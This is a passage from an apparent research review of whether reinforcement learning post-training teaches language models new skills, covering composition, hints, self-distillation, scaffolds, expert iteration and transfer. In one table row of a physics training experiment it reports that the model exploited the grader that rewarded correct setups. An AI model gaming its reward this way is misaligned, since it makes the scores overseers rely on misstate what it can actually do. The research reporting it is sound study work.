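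The model applied what it had learned to another task, which favours the view of Yuan and colleagues. In Countdown, a player uses arithmetic to combine given numbers into a target. A model fine-tuned on basic Countdown problems solved about 17% of those with three numbers. Reinforcement learning on single string functions raised this to around 20%, and including combined functions raised it to 35%, though neither run included Countdown problems. Without the basic Countdown training, the model failed completely.

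### Separate lessons are not enough

A few months earlier, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) reached a much more pessimistic conclusion in *OMEGA*. They wrote 40 templates for mathematics problems and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 1,000 problems at a time. To test composition, they trained the model on two skills separately and then gave it problems that required both. For example, they trained it to find the greatest common divisor of two integers and to find the roots of a polynomial, then asked it for the greatest common divisor of two polynomials. The model improved strongly at the separate skills, but in almost every case this didn't reliably carry over to the combined problems.

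Training helped more on harder versions of familiar problems than on problems that looked familiar but needed a different method. On logic puzzles, where the base model scored 30%, training on easy puzzles added 61 points on puzzles of the same difficulty and 53 on harder ones. In geometry, the gains were 31 and 8 points. When a problem needed a different method, accuracy mostly stayed near zero. The base model had done unusually well on one such test, about the rank of matrices, and training lowered its score.

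Yuan and colleagues offer a convincing explanation for the failure to combine skills. OMEGA's training never included combined problems, so the model was never rewarded for combining skills. The model that Yuan and colleagues trained on single functions failed in the same way. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) supports this explanation. It found that training on combined tasks also improved the individual skills, but that training on individual skills might not be enough for tasks that combine them.

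However, this explanation may not cover everything OMEGA tested. Its designers chose problems that a model can't solve by applying one skill and then the other, whereas the string functions are simply applied in sequence. Adding combined problems to OMEGA's training would show whether the same remedy works there. Park, Kaur and Arora point out in *How Does RL Induce Skill Composition?* that researchers often confuse composition with handling longer problems. A chain of five functions tests both, so part of the gain on the longest chains may come from keeping track of more steps.

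### Shortcuts that nobody demonstrated

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) generated all of their model's training data, so the objection that Llama had already seen nested functions doesn't apply. Their paper, *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, also appears on the ICML website as *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*. The data was based on an invented grammar with 20 symbols, each of which can expand into one or more short strings. In pretraining, the model saw long series of single steps, some replacing a symbol with one of its strings and others contracting a string back into its symbol.

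The model then had to contract a long string to a single symbol, and it earned a reward only if its answer was properly formatted and ended in the right symbol. On the harder problems, contracting one step at a time took more than the 256 tokens allowed, so the model needed shortcuts that combined steps. For example, if "ae" contracts to "c" and "bc" to "a", the model can go straight from "bae" to "a". Pretraining contained no combined steps. Because the grammar is known, a program can check whether each shortcut is valid.

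On the two hardest levels, the base model solved none of 32 problems in 1,024 attempts each, while the trained model solved problems of this kind within 16 attempts. During training, the model first got better at single steps. Valid shortcuts began to spread after about 5,000 updates, and by about update 12,500 they outnumbered single steps. By the end, the model was mostly reusing shortcuts it had found earlier rather than hitting on them by luck.

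Rejection fine-tuning improved faster at first but then levelled off. It also produced plenty of shortcuts, but many were invalid. Abdulsalam and colleagues trace the difference to the failed answers, which rejection fine-tuning throws away. Take a group of G answers with n successes, and let k⁺ be the number of successes and k⁻ the number of failures that contain a certain kind of step. From GRPO's formula for advantages, the push on that step is proportional to

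k⁺/n − k⁻/(G − n)

Suppose two of eight answers succeed, and an invalid shortcut appears in one of the successes and five of the six failures. The shortcut's rate among successes minus its rate among failures is 0.50 − 0.83 = −0.33, so GRPO makes the shortcut less likely. Rejection fine-tuning would train the model to use the shortcut, because it appears in a successful answer.

The model never reliably developed shortcuts when contractions seldom followed one another in the pretraining data. Adding more contractions without arranging them in sequences didn't help. Pretraining had to include practice at carrying a reduction through several steps, even though the model never saw those steps merged.

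These procedures are new, but the model needed them because of the token limit. With a higher limit, the base model might have solved many of the same problems one step at a time. So the gap at 1,024 attempts shows that reinforcement learning can produce a faster method, but it is weaker evidence that the base model couldn't have solved the problems.

The researchers then repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, on simplifying logic circuits. They replaced the names of the logic gates with meaningless tokens and used SFT to teach the model to remove one gate at a time. After GRPO, the model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 problems at four levels that were too long to solve this way, with 16 attempts per problem. The SFT model rarely solved any of them in 1,024 attempts. The GRPO model also used a shortcut that training had neither demonstrated nor required, and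 applied it correctly in 7 of 9 circuits. This is evidence that the model learned a general operation rather than memorised strings, although the shortcut resembles those that training did require, and Qwen had probably seen the underlying logic in pretraining.

### From zero to 100% on a new puzzle

In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested a skill for which the base model had no recorded success. Their set of programming tasks, DELTA, includes puzzles based on Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game in which players build machines that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. The researchers invented new puzzles and a programming language for the machines. In one family of puzzles, the machine must accept a tape if it contains a certain sequence of colours, such as green, green, red, blue, blue.

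Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which was already post-trained, solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts at each. Those 12,800 failures imply, with 95% confidence, an average success rate below about 1 in 4,300. Ordinary pass/fail training made no progress because no attempts earned a reward. The researchers then gave each program partial credit for the share of test cases it passed. The model improved for about 100 steps and then stalled, and it still almost never wrote a fully correct program.

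But training worked when they switched from partial credit back to pass/fail rewards. For about 450 steps, fewer than 1% of programs passed every test. Then the success rate rose sharply, and the final model solved all the test puzzles. Each step used 48 puzzles with 16 answers each, so the model wrote about 346,000 programs before the rise. Stopping after 300 steps would have led to the wrong conclusion that reinforcement learning can't teach this task.

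This is among the strongest evidence that reinforcement learning can take an existing model from almost no ability to mastery, though the skill it mastered is narrow. One general construction, a machine that tracks how much of the sequence it has seen, solves every puzzle in the family, and computer science textbooks describe similar machines. The model may have learned to express a familiar idea in an unfamiliar language. It also received partial credit for programs that were nearly right, which isn't available for tasks where a partly correct answer is hard to recognise.

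A model can also get past the point where every attempt fails by building its own training examples. In *Compositional Self-Improvement*, Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a small Transformer trained on chains of one and two of Yuan and colleagues' string functions. Direct reinforcement learning on chains of five never produced a correct answer, even with twice the compute. The researchers then had the model solve one function at a time, fed each result into the next, and used the final result as a training example for the whole chain. Only 77% of these examples were correct, but after a short round of SFT on them, the model improved steadily with reinforcement learning.

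No stronger model supplied the answers, but people supplied the method for splitting up the problem. When direct reinforcement learning already had some successes to learn from, the warm-up mostly reduced the compute needed. On programs made of three Python functions, a model with the warm-up reached 55.6% using half the compute, while one without it reached 54.3% using the full amount.

### Chess

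Chess makes it easier to see what changes inside a solution, because a strong chess program can judge each move, while answers to the string-function and colour-machine tasks are only right or wrong as a whole. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), Shen, Li and colleagues pretrained models with between 5 million and 1 billion parameters on games people played online. They then used SFT to teach the models to write out possible continuations before choosing a move, and GRPO to train them on puzzles, with a reward only if every move in the solution was right.

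On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mainly strengthened correct moves that the SFT model already preferred. On hard ones, it could lead the model to choose correct moves that the SFT model had almost never chosen, but it also reinforced wrong moves. This helps explain why pass@1 rose consistently while pass@16 stayed nearly flat for the larger models and sometimes fell slightly. Pass@16 rose for the smallest model compared, which had 20 million parameters. A flat pass@16 can therefore occur even when a model learns to solve some new puzzles, if it stops solving others.

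A chess move that a model almost never plays is easier to find by chance than a proof it almost never writes. A typical position has around 30 legal moves, so random play would find the right one about once in 30 tries. A three-move solution would take about 27,000 tries. The model has to discover which legal move to play, but the pretraining games already included every kind of move.

Shen and colleagues also measured how pretraining affects the returns from reinforcement learning. Over the range they tested, the score with one attempt followed

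R(C) = R₀ + B · log₁₀(C / C₀)

where C is the computing used for reinforcement learning and R₀ is the score at a reference amount C₀. Each tenfold increase in C adds B points. A model's pretraining loss, which measures how badly it predicts unseen games, allowed them to predict its score after a given amount of reinforcement learning. The slope B grew roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of pretraining tokens. A 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematical text showed the same pattern, with longer pretraining leading to faster gains.

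Better pretraining therefore makes reinforcement learning more productive, but as total computing grows, a larger share of it should go to reinforcement learning. For the 20-million-parameter model, the best share rose from 5% to 32%. The law is consistent with both sides of the dispute, since a better-pretrained model may have more hidden skill to elicit or better parts from which to build new skills. The law is a straight-line approximation to a curve that must eventually flatten, so it cannot predict the highest score that reinforcement learning can reach.

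### Choosing between known methods

In *Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026), the gains came mostly from choosing better among methods the model already had. The researchers gave Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct arithmetic problems in an invented notation, where every result wraps around at 11. Some problems give a starting number and ask for the result of several operations. Others give the result and ask for the starting number. A solution can work forwards through the operations, which suits the first type, or backwards from the result, which suits the second.

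Researchers fine-tuned three versions of a model on problems with 2 to 5 steps, one with forward solutions, one with backward solutions and one with a random mixture of the two. They then trained each version with GRPO on problems with 6 to 9 steps.

| Methods in the SFT examples | After SFT, 2 to 5 steps | After GRPO, 6 to 9 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Forwards only | about 80% | about 60% |
| Backwards only | about 80% | about 50% |
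| Both | about 80% | at least 95% |

The version that could use both methods learned which one suited each type of problem. The other two improved on the type that suited their one method but made essentially no progress on the other type, and neither learned the missing method. Harder training problems improved the methods a model had, but this contributed less than choosing well between them.

A model can improve a great deal this way without learning a new method. Before GRPO, the version with both methods picked between them at random, so it already reached good solutions to both types of problem about half the time. Ordinary pass@k tests would easily find those solutions.

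Like Yuan and colleagues, Krishnamurthy and colleagues saw their model get better at chaining several steps together. Yuan and colleagues call the ability to combine functions a new skill, but Krishnamurthy and colleagues count their model's gain as an improvement to an existing method and saw no new methods emerge. The conclusions differ partly because the arithmetic model had already been trained on solutions with 2 to 5 steps during SFT, while the string model had practised only one function at a time and had more left to learn. The rest is a disagreement about how different a method must be to count as new.

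### Which conditions reconcile the results?

Most of the disagreements between these studies are much smaller after accounting for what the model could do before training and what the training rewarded. Reinforcement learning added the most when the model already had the parts of a skill, could not yet combine them reliably, and trained on problems that required combining them. OMEGA's composition tests met the first two conditions, but the model had not trained on problems that required the combination. Familiar mathematics often does not meet the second condition, because the base model can already solve most problems given enough attempts.

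Reinforcement learning also needs something to reward. The word problems with 11 to 14 operations provided occasional successes from the start, while the Manufactoria puzzles needed partial credit and the five-function chains needed home-made examples. Whether a task is at the edge of a model's competence therefore depends partly on the training method. The same model can learn a puzzle with partial credit that it had no hope of learning with pass/fail rewards.

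Training may also need to continue long after it seems to have stalled. Shortcuts in the invented grammar took thousands of updates to appear, and the Manufactoria model plateaued for 450 steps. Many negative results come from shorter runs. But longer training isn't enough on its own, because Wu and colleagues followed a run in ordinary mathematics in which the losses grew with every stage.

The role of SFT is still disputed. Rejection fine-tuning did badly at composition in Yuan and colleagues' experiments and in the invented grammar, but next-token training on worked solutions did very well on Zhang, Neubig and Yue's word problems. The difference most likely comes from the source of the examples. Rejection fine-tuning uses only the model's own successes, which are few and may contain bad steps, whereas a program wrote the worked solutions and got every step right. If this is correct, these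 experiments show an advantage of learning from failures as well as successes, but not that a new skill requires reinforcement learning.

### Odd language as a sign of new skill

In October 2026, researchers reported that odd language in a model's reasoning arises when RLVR trains behaviour that the base model lacks. A plausible explanation is that training makes familiar text more common when the base model already has a way of writing a solution, but otherwise rewards any text that leads to the right final answer, even if it is unreadable. The shortcuts in the invented grammar are a simple example, because those steps appeared nowhere in the model's pretraining data.

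Odd language could then be an easily checked sign that a training run has gone beyond elicitation, even for models whose pretraining data is secret. It would not be proof, because a tight token limit also rewards compressed writing, and GRPO reinforces every token in a successful answer equally, including meaningless quirks. R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese, but this doesn't show whether any particular piece of its mathematics was new. One could rewrite the odd passages in plain language and see whether the model still reaches the right answer. If it does, the strange wording was probably incidental.

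### How far do toy models speak for large ones?

A single small model that learns a new procedure through reinforcement learning refutes the claim that such training only amplifies complete solutions the base model already produces. But a small-model result can't establish how often this happens in large models. A model pretrained only on word problems about zoos and schools has few ways to reach an answer, and researchers can choose new problems just beyond its training data. A model trained on much of the internet has seen many more kinds of problems, so more of its gains are likely to come from eliciting skills it already has. It also has far more component skills to combine, which could make new combinations easier to learn.

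The artificial tasks also suit reinforcement learning unusually well. Their difficulty rises one operation or one function at a time, so a model that masters one level is well prepared for the next, and a program can check every answer. Research mathematics seldom progresses so gradually, and there may be no exercise of intermediate difficulty between a textbook theorem and an open conjecture.

Experiments on existing language models provide some evidence that reinforcement learning can add a skill. Qwen3-4B learned new shortcuts for circuits and a new kind of puzzle, and Llama learned to combine functions it had only just encountered. But these models have at most 8 billion parameters, each learned a narrow task, and all had already been post-trained. The general conditions, such as already having the component skills and getting some reward, probably apply to larger models because they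 follow from how the training works. The numbers, such as 1% exposure or 450 steps on a plateau, are specific to the experiments that produced them.

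## Removing the help: hints, teachers, search and scaffolds

The Manufactoria model needed partial credit to learn its puzzles, but it solved the test puzzles without help. Researchers test many other models with the help still in place, such as a scaffold, a search program or written instructions, so part of the score comes from the help. Removing the help shows how much the model can do by itself.

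### Four scores instead of two

The test measures the model before and after training, with and without the help, which gives four scores. Suppose post-training raises two coding models' scores from 40% to 70% inside a scaffold that runs tests and lets the model retry, but has a different effect on a third model.

| Invented model | Before, alone | After, alone | Before, with scaffold | After, with scaffold |
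|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 35 | 40 | 70 |
| B | 30 | 60 | 40 | 70 |
| C | 30 | 60 | 60 | 62 |

Model A keeps only 5 of its 30 points without the scaffold. Training mostly taught it to work with the scaffold, perhaps by reading test results more carefully. That is useful to anyone who always runs the model with the scaffold, but it is no reason to expect a large gain elsewhere. Model B keeps all 30 points, so its gain doesn't depend on the scaffold. The gain could still be elicitation, because a better prompt might have brought the untrained model to 60% too. Model C seems to have gained almost nothing when tested only with the scaffold, but it can now do alone what it used to need the scaffold for.

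The dependence of a gain on the help is

D = (gain with the help) − (gain without it)

which is 25 points for A, 0 for B and −28 for C. D is noisy because it combines four measurements. On a test of 500 problems with scores near 50%, each score has a standard error of about 2.2 points, and D has one of about 4.5 if the errors are independent. A score near 100% also leaves little room for a gain, which can make D look smaller than it is.

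If a model had help only during training, the most useful comparison is with a second model trained the same way without it. The developer pays for that help once, whereas a scaffold that calls the model 85 times for each question makes every answer cost about 85 times as much as a single call.

### Hints that make hard problems learnable

A hint can give GRPO successes to learn from on problems that the model would otherwise almost always fail. Suppose a solution has two halves, and the model gets each half right 5% of the time. It completes the solution once in 400 attempts, so only 4% of groups of 16 attempts contain a success. If the prompt supplies the first half, the share rises to 56%.

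In *QuestA*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) tried this on OpenMath-Nemotron-1.5B, a small mathematics model already trained with SFT. They chose 26,000 of the hardest problems from a set of 220,000 and added the first half of a reference solution to each prompt. After dropping the problems that had become too easy, they trained the model until it stopped improving, then repeated the process with only the first quarter of each solution. The test prompts contained no hints. The score, averaged over 32 attempts per problem, rose from 61.8% to 72.5% on AIME 2024 and from 49.5% to 62.3% on AIME 2025.

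It isn't obvious that training with hints should improve performance without them, since the model is never rewarded for writing the first half of a solution. The improvement surprised Li and colleagues too. They prove that a suitable hint cuts the number of attempts needed in training to roughly its square root, such as from a million to a thousand, but the proof doesn't explain why the skill carries over to problems without hints.

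QuestA also reports running GRPO without hints for 1,000 steps, on either about 4,000 easy problems or about 4,000 hard ones. Training on the easy problems lowered pass@k at large k, while training on the hard ones slowly raised it. So some of QuestA's benefit comes from training on hard problems, and the hints mainly make that training faster.

Shan Yang's retest of released models found a smaller gain for QuestA. On 276 recent competition problems, the model gained only about 3 points when held to its training limit of 24,000 tokens, rather than the 32,000 that Li and colleagues had allowed, because the share of answers it finished fell from 93% to 63%. KnowRL, which was trained from the same starting point with short statements of relevant knowledge added to 78% of the prompts, gained about 11 points.

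On 671 harder physics problems, QuestA reliably solved 10 that its starting model had failed in all eight attempts, and KnowRL solved 9. These were the highest counts among the twenty models, and 13 of the 19 still counted as solved when a language model checked the answers. But KnowRL was trained on QuestA's problems, so the choice of problems may explain why both models did best. Yang also points out that papers on QuestA, Scaf-GRPO and similar methods report scores measured without hints but don't check how much of the gain comes from finishing in time.

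*Placing Puzzle Pieces Where They Matter* (2026) argues that hints that reveal too much of a solution make a model's reasoning less varied and lower pass@k. Its method looks for the one step where the model gets stuck, such as a missing lemma, and supplies only that step.

### Written skills for agents

Agents that act over many steps in a simulated shop or household often get help from written strategies called skills. *SkillScaffold* (2026) has the model try each training task without skills first, then adds skills mainly where every attempt failed. On those tasks, the skills raised the success rate by 21.1 points.

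The researchers took training tasks on which skills had helped early on and tested later versions of the model on them without skills. Success rose by 16.6 to 65.0 points on four benchmarks, though the rise on one could be chance. These figures probably overstate what the skills contributed. The tasks were chosen because the model did badly on them without skills, so its scores would tend to rise on a second measurement anyway, and ordinary reinforcement learning might have raised them too. The tasks also came from training, so the result doesn't show that the model could handle new ones.

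*PATS* (2026) makes the missing comparison on a small scale by training the same starting model with and without skills. When tested without skills, the model trained with them gave a higher probability to 24 successful records of the task than the model trained without them. This is weak evidence of a general ability, because the starting model wrote those records with the skills in its prompt, and they covered only two game files.

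The contents of the training text can determine whether a model becomes dependent on help. *SkillCore* (2026) compares SFT on two versions of the same records of agents' work, one with the calls to general skills left in and one with them removed. No skills were available in the test.

| Training | 8B model: calls for missing skills | 8B model: wins against starting model | 72B model: calls for missing skills | 72B model: wins against starting model |
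|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7% | | 33.6% | |
| Skill calls removed | 2.6% | 82.8% | 0.9% | 62.4% |
| Skill calls left in | 44.5% | 58.9% | 59.5% | 35.1% |

Leaving the skill calls in the training text made both models call unavailable skills far more often, and the larger model performed worse than before training. The amount of training and the source material were the same, so the difference must come from the text that was removed.

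### A teacher that has seen the answer

A reference solution can also help without appearing in the student's prompt. In on-policy self-distillation, one language model serves as both student and teacher. The student is given only the problem and writes an answer. The teacher is given the problem and the solution, and computes its own probabilities for each next token in the student's answer. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, usually by reducing the KL divergence between them. The student therefore gets a correction at every token, whereas GRPO assigns one score to the whole answer. *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026) also describes a variant in which the teacher writes the answers and both roles improve together.

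To test whether the student learns what the solution contains, *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) gives the teacher a solution to an unrelated problem. Averaged over five model settings, this worked better than showing the teacher the correct final answer. So at least some of the benefit must come from something other than information about the problem. Any worked solution might prompt the teacher to write more carefully, much as a good opening word improved some base models.

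The content of the help still seems to matter. In *Disentangling Self-Distillation* (2026), students learned less when the teacher saw only the final answer than when it saw a full reference response. Both papers suggest that a final answer alone is a poor teaching aid.

The method can also do harm. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation* found that OLMo-3-7B-Think, which already wrote long chains of thought, got worse in every condition of the answer-only tests. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a critical review, reports that the same information can harm thinking models and help instruction-tuned ones. This is probably because a teacher that knows the solution doesn't need to hesitate or check its work, so the student unlearns these habits, which it still needs when it isn't given the answer.

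### Five ways to supply a physics setup

Shan Yang tested more directly whether a model can absorb knowledge it lacks. A physics student has to decide which principle applies and which forces or quantities matter before doing any algebra. Yang calls these decisions the setup, and supplied it in five ways while training Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, an already post-trained model, with reinforcement learning. A control run used plain reinforcement learning. The last column compares each model with the control on 87 new problems that the starting model had solved at most once in eight attempts.

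| How the setup was supplied | Change on training problems | Score on new problems against plain RL (points, 95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Hint in the prompt, gradually withdrawn | Setup statements made: 55% to 92% | +1 (−1 to 3) |
| Derivations from a teacher that had the setup | Success on the problems covered: 12% to 59% | −5 (−8 to −3) |
| Setup written by the model and graded | Correct setups: 29% to 45% | −3 (−5 to −1) |
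| SFT on answers that open with questions about the setup | 99% of answers open with questions | No better than the starting model |
| Reward for a correct setup | The model exploited the grader | Not measurable |

Every method changed what the model did in training, but none clearly beat plain reinforcement learning on new problems. Plain reinforcement learning raised the score from 16% to 26%, and nearly all of the gain came from the model finishing more answers.

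The setups helped while they were in the prompt. The untrained model at least partly solved 6% of 160 hard training problems within eight attempts. That rose to 35% with the correct setup in the prompt, and to 17.5% with only a well-chosen question about the setup. In terms of the four scores, the help worked before training, but training didn't make it unnecessary.

Practice similarly helped only on the problems practiced. When Yang trained the model repeatedly on 60 hard problems, its success rate on them rose from 10% to 28%, but it didn't improve on 293 other hard problems or on the new ones.

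The experiment was small, with one run per method and at most sixty updates, compared with 2,000 training steps for QuestA. It could detect a gain about a third the size of the gain from plain reinforcement learning, but might miss a smaller one. Most of the new problems also came with figures that the model saw only as text, which may have limited how much a better setup could help. The results are evidence against a quick transfer of supplied knowledge, but they don't show what longer training would do.

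### Expert iteration

Search can also act as a teacher. In expert iteration, a slow search finds better answers than the model would give without searching, and training teaches the model to give those answers directly. The improved model then guides the next search, which finds even better answers.

The best-known example is AlphaGo Zero. Its network takes a Go position and gives a probability for each move and an estimate v of who will win. During training, the program ran 1,600 simulated continuations before every move, guided by the network. If the search tried move a N(a) times, the training target for that move was

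π(a) ∝ N(a)^(1/τ)

where τ controls how strongly the target favours the most-visited move. The network learned to match these targets and to predict the winner z by minimising

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) · log p(a)

plus a small penalty on large weights, where p(a) is the network's own probability for the move. The search therefore gave the network a detailed lesson for every position, and not only the final result of the game.

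*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, reports the finished program's Elo rating with and without search. A 200-point Elo lead means winning about 75% of games.

| Program | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero's network, no search | 3,055 |
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion in 2015 | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol in 2016 | 3,739 |
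| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 |

Without looking ahead, the network was nearly as strong as a 2015 program that searched with 176 graphics processors. It had started from random play, so a very large gain remained even without search. But its superhuman strength also depended on search, which added another 2,130 points when used at every move, equivalent to odds of more than 100,000 to one in a single game.

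Expert iteration suits formal mathematics, as it suits Go, because a program can check every step. *Scaling up Multi-Turn Off-Policy RL and Multi-Agent Tree Search for LLM Step-Provers* (2025) describes a language model that proposes one proof step at a time while a search program explores continuations. Each round runs about ten million searches over some three million problems, then trains the model on the steps of the successful proofs. In *OptProver* (2026), pass@1 and pass@32 rose sharply after the first round of expert iteration and more slowly after that. The rise in pass@32 suggests that the model learned to solve new problems, beyond becoming more reliable, although 32 attempts are too few to rule out that it could already solve them occasionally.

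Ordinary written reasoning has been harder to improve this way. *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that DeepSeek struggled to improve its model iteratively with tree search while developing R1. One problem is that the same idea can be worded in many ways. A Go program can count how often it has tried a move, but a language model may explore ten phrasings of one step as ten different steps.

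Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning*, avoided this problem by searching in board games instead. They trained game-playing networks by self-play, turned the search records into written explanations of why one move was better than another, and fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base on them. Without any search at test time, the model's win rate in games it hadn't trained on rose from 15% to 45%, and its average on six mathematics tests rose from 24.1% to 36.6%. The gain in games is good evidence that the model retained some of the benefit of search. The gain in mathematics may partly come from better formatting. Molfetta and colleagues also found that the size of the mathematics gain depended on the starting model.

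### Can a model absorb its own scaffold?

Gai, Block and Risteski (2026) came close to running the full four-score test in *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*. Their scaffold calls Qwen3-1.7B many times on one competition problem. It collects independent solutions, then has the model write a new solution from each small group, repeating the grouping step until one solution is left. They trained the same model to write out the whole process in a single answer, using only runs that ended correctly.

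The model scored about 31% alone and 43.6% with a scaffold of 85 calls. After training, it scored about 36% alone, so training gave it roughly 40% of the scaffold's benefit. The main results don't include the trained model's score with the scaffold, which would show whether the gains from training and from the scaffold add up.

Training more of the model's weights hardly helped, but a student with 4 billion parameters closed the gap. A larger model probably scores higher before any training, which makes that comparison less informative. The experiments with bracket sequences and box-pushing puzzles are cleaner because the researchers trained small models from scratch. Again, students of the same size did worse than the scaffold, and larger ones matched it.

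They also prove that some scaffolds do more than a model can do in one short answer. The task is to decide whether a route leads from one point to another in a network of one-way links. The scaffold needs the model only to determine whether a single link exists. It keeps a list of the points reached so far and queries the model about further links, which takes at most N² queries for N points. Under a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory, a model of fixed depth can't solve every such problem alone if its chain of thought grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. For a thousand points, the input has a million entries and that logarithm is about 20, so the chain would be a small multiple of 20 tokens.

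The proof doesn't cover reasoning models, which write thousands of tokens. In another experiment, Gai and colleagues trained a model on arithmetic that takes 20 steps. The model matched its scaffold once it had learned to write 19 of the steps. Wolf, Wies and Shashua (2026), in *When Does In-Context Search Help?*, prove that a model can learn to search within its own chain of thought from records of searches. Searching this way greatly reduces the number of attempts the model needs if it can reliably find its early mistakes. Otherwise, looking back at earlier attempts is no better than starting afresh.

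Moving search into the chain of thought therefore removes the scaffold but not all of the compute it used, because the model still writes the extra tokens. If training uses as much compute as a million model calls and reduces 85 calls per question to one of the same length, it saves compute overall after about 12,000 questions. The saving would be smaller in the experiment with Qwen3-1.7B, because the trained model had to write several attempts in one long answer. The trained model was also less accurate than the scaffold.

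### The same model in different scaffolds

Scores for coding agents are usually published under the model's name, but the scaffold can matter as much. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites results in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% with a specialised coding scaffold and 34% with a general-purpose one, while GPT-5 scored 46% and 12%. By contrast, six leading models on another coding test differed by 4.9 points when they all used the same scaffold.

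The gaps between scaffolds that suit the task are much smaller. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, found differences of 0 to 8 points for the same model, and only the largest was clearly more than chance. But the tokens used per solved task varied up to fortyfold. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports results for three models in three scaffolds on 642 programming tasks. The task explained 32% of the variation in success, the model 2.7% and the scaffold 0.3%.

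The 0.3% figure understates the scaffold's importance. If one scaffold solved 45% of tasks and another 55%, the choice between them would explain only 1% of the variation, because success on any single task is so unpredictable. When success rates are near 50%, 0.3% means that a scaffold's success rate typically differs from the average by about 3 percentage points.

Some reported effects may also be noise. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found that changing the scaffold cut the number of customer-service tasks GPT-4o solved from 10 to 6 out of 15, but chance alone could shift a result by about 2 tasks. To separate real effects from noise, *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) compares scaffold changes with reruns of the same setup. It still finds real effects for particular pairs of model and scaffold, though the better scaffold for one model can be the worse one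 for another. In *Finding the Right Fit* (2026), Claude beat GPT on a test of command-line work in one scaffold but lost in three others, by as much as 30 points. A new model's lead over an old one can therefore depend on the scaffold used to test them.

### Do newer models still need scaffolds?

Newer models seem to need less elaborate scaffolds. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey, collects scores on SWE-bench, which tests agents on fixing real software bugs. Depending on the scaffold, GPT-4o scored between 23.2% and 38.8%, and Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 between 73.2% and 77.6%. The Opus range mixes two versions of the model, so the scaffold's effect may be even smaller than it suggests. A minimal scaffold reached 76.8%, close to the best score. In one scaffold, replacing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Opus 4 added 24 points.

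The result was similar for QED-Nano, a small model trained by reinforcement learning to write olympiad proofs. Gai and colleagues put it in their branching scaffold and found no clear gain with up to seven calls per problem. They found a clear gain only with a much larger scaffold, although the problems came from the model's training set, where it had less room to improve.

Models still need some kinds of scaffold. A model can learn in training to plan, check and try again in its own reasoning, without instructions to do so, but it still needs a connection to the files that need fixing and a program that runs the tests. The large drops for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 also show that a recent model can do badly in an unsuitable scaffold.

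These comparisons are between finished models that differ in both pretraining and post-training, so they can't isolate the effect of post-training. *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) comes closer by changing the scaffold after training. Its agents build machine learning models and submit predictions. A 30-billion-parameter model trained by SFT on records from one scaffold made valid submissions on only 17.7% of tasks in another. The same model trained instead in the paper's sandbox of artificial tasks did so on 83.9%, and the quality of its submissions also ranked well above the untrained model's. Much of what the SFT model had learned was apparently how to operate its original scaffold.

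## Transfer to other tasks and survival under further training

A reasoning model can do badly when the subject changes, just as an agent can when moved to an unfamiliar scaffold. Many papers on reinforcement learning would miss this because they train models on mathematics or programming and then test them on the same subject. They also tend to measure gains as soon as training ends, although developers often go on to train the model on something else.

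### From mathematics to medicine and law

*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 publicly released models that had gone through reinforcement learning with the models they started from, most of which were already post-trained. The 16 tests covered mathematics, programming and knowledge-intensive subjects such as medicine, law and finance. On average, the 18 models gained 2.9 points in the subjects they had trained on and lost 3.2 points in the others.

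Individual models varied far more than these averages suggest:

| Model | Training subject | Change in that subject (points) | Change in other subjects (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | Mathematics | +5.4 | +1.7 |
| OREAL-7B | Mathematics | −0.4 | +8.4 |
| Absolute Zero Reasoner, 7B | Programming | +30.1 | −23.3 |
| Absolute Zero Reasoner, 14B | Programming | +25.0 | +24.3 |
| Fino1-8B | Finance | −3.8 | −27.9 |
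| Median of all 18 | | +1.7 | −2.5 |

Three models lost between 23 and 28 points outside their training subjects. The other models gained an average of 1.3 points there. The two Absolute Zero models come from the same project and differ in size, yet one lost as many points outside its training subjects as the other gained. Eight of the 18 models lost points in the subjects they had trained on.

Some of these changes probably reflect answer format. PubMedQA consists of medical questions answered yes, no or maybe, and Fino1's score on it fell from 3.3% to 1.3%. Guessing would score about 33%, so the grader can't have recognised most of the answers from either Fino1 or its starting model.

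In a more controlled experiment, Hu and colleagues used GRPO to train three copies of a small model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, each on 40,000 problems from a single subject area. The copy trained on mathematics gained 3.1 points in mathematics and lost an average of 1.8 points elsewhere. It improved at programming but got worse in knowledge-intensive subjects. The copy trained on programming also got worse in those subjects. The copy trained on knowledge-intensive problems improved at mathematics but did worse on knowledge-intensive tests.

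The researchers argue that mathematics and programming share a structured kind of reasoning, with fixed logical steps, while legal or medical questions may require judgement about incomplete information. This fits the results for the first two copies. For the third, they suggest that unstructured reasoning includes the structured kind, but that doesn't explain why the copy got worse at the tasks it was trained on. A simpler possibility is that all three copies learned to finish more of their answers within the token limit, which helps most on long mathematics problems. Shan Yang found that this was the main gain for many small models when the limit was tight.

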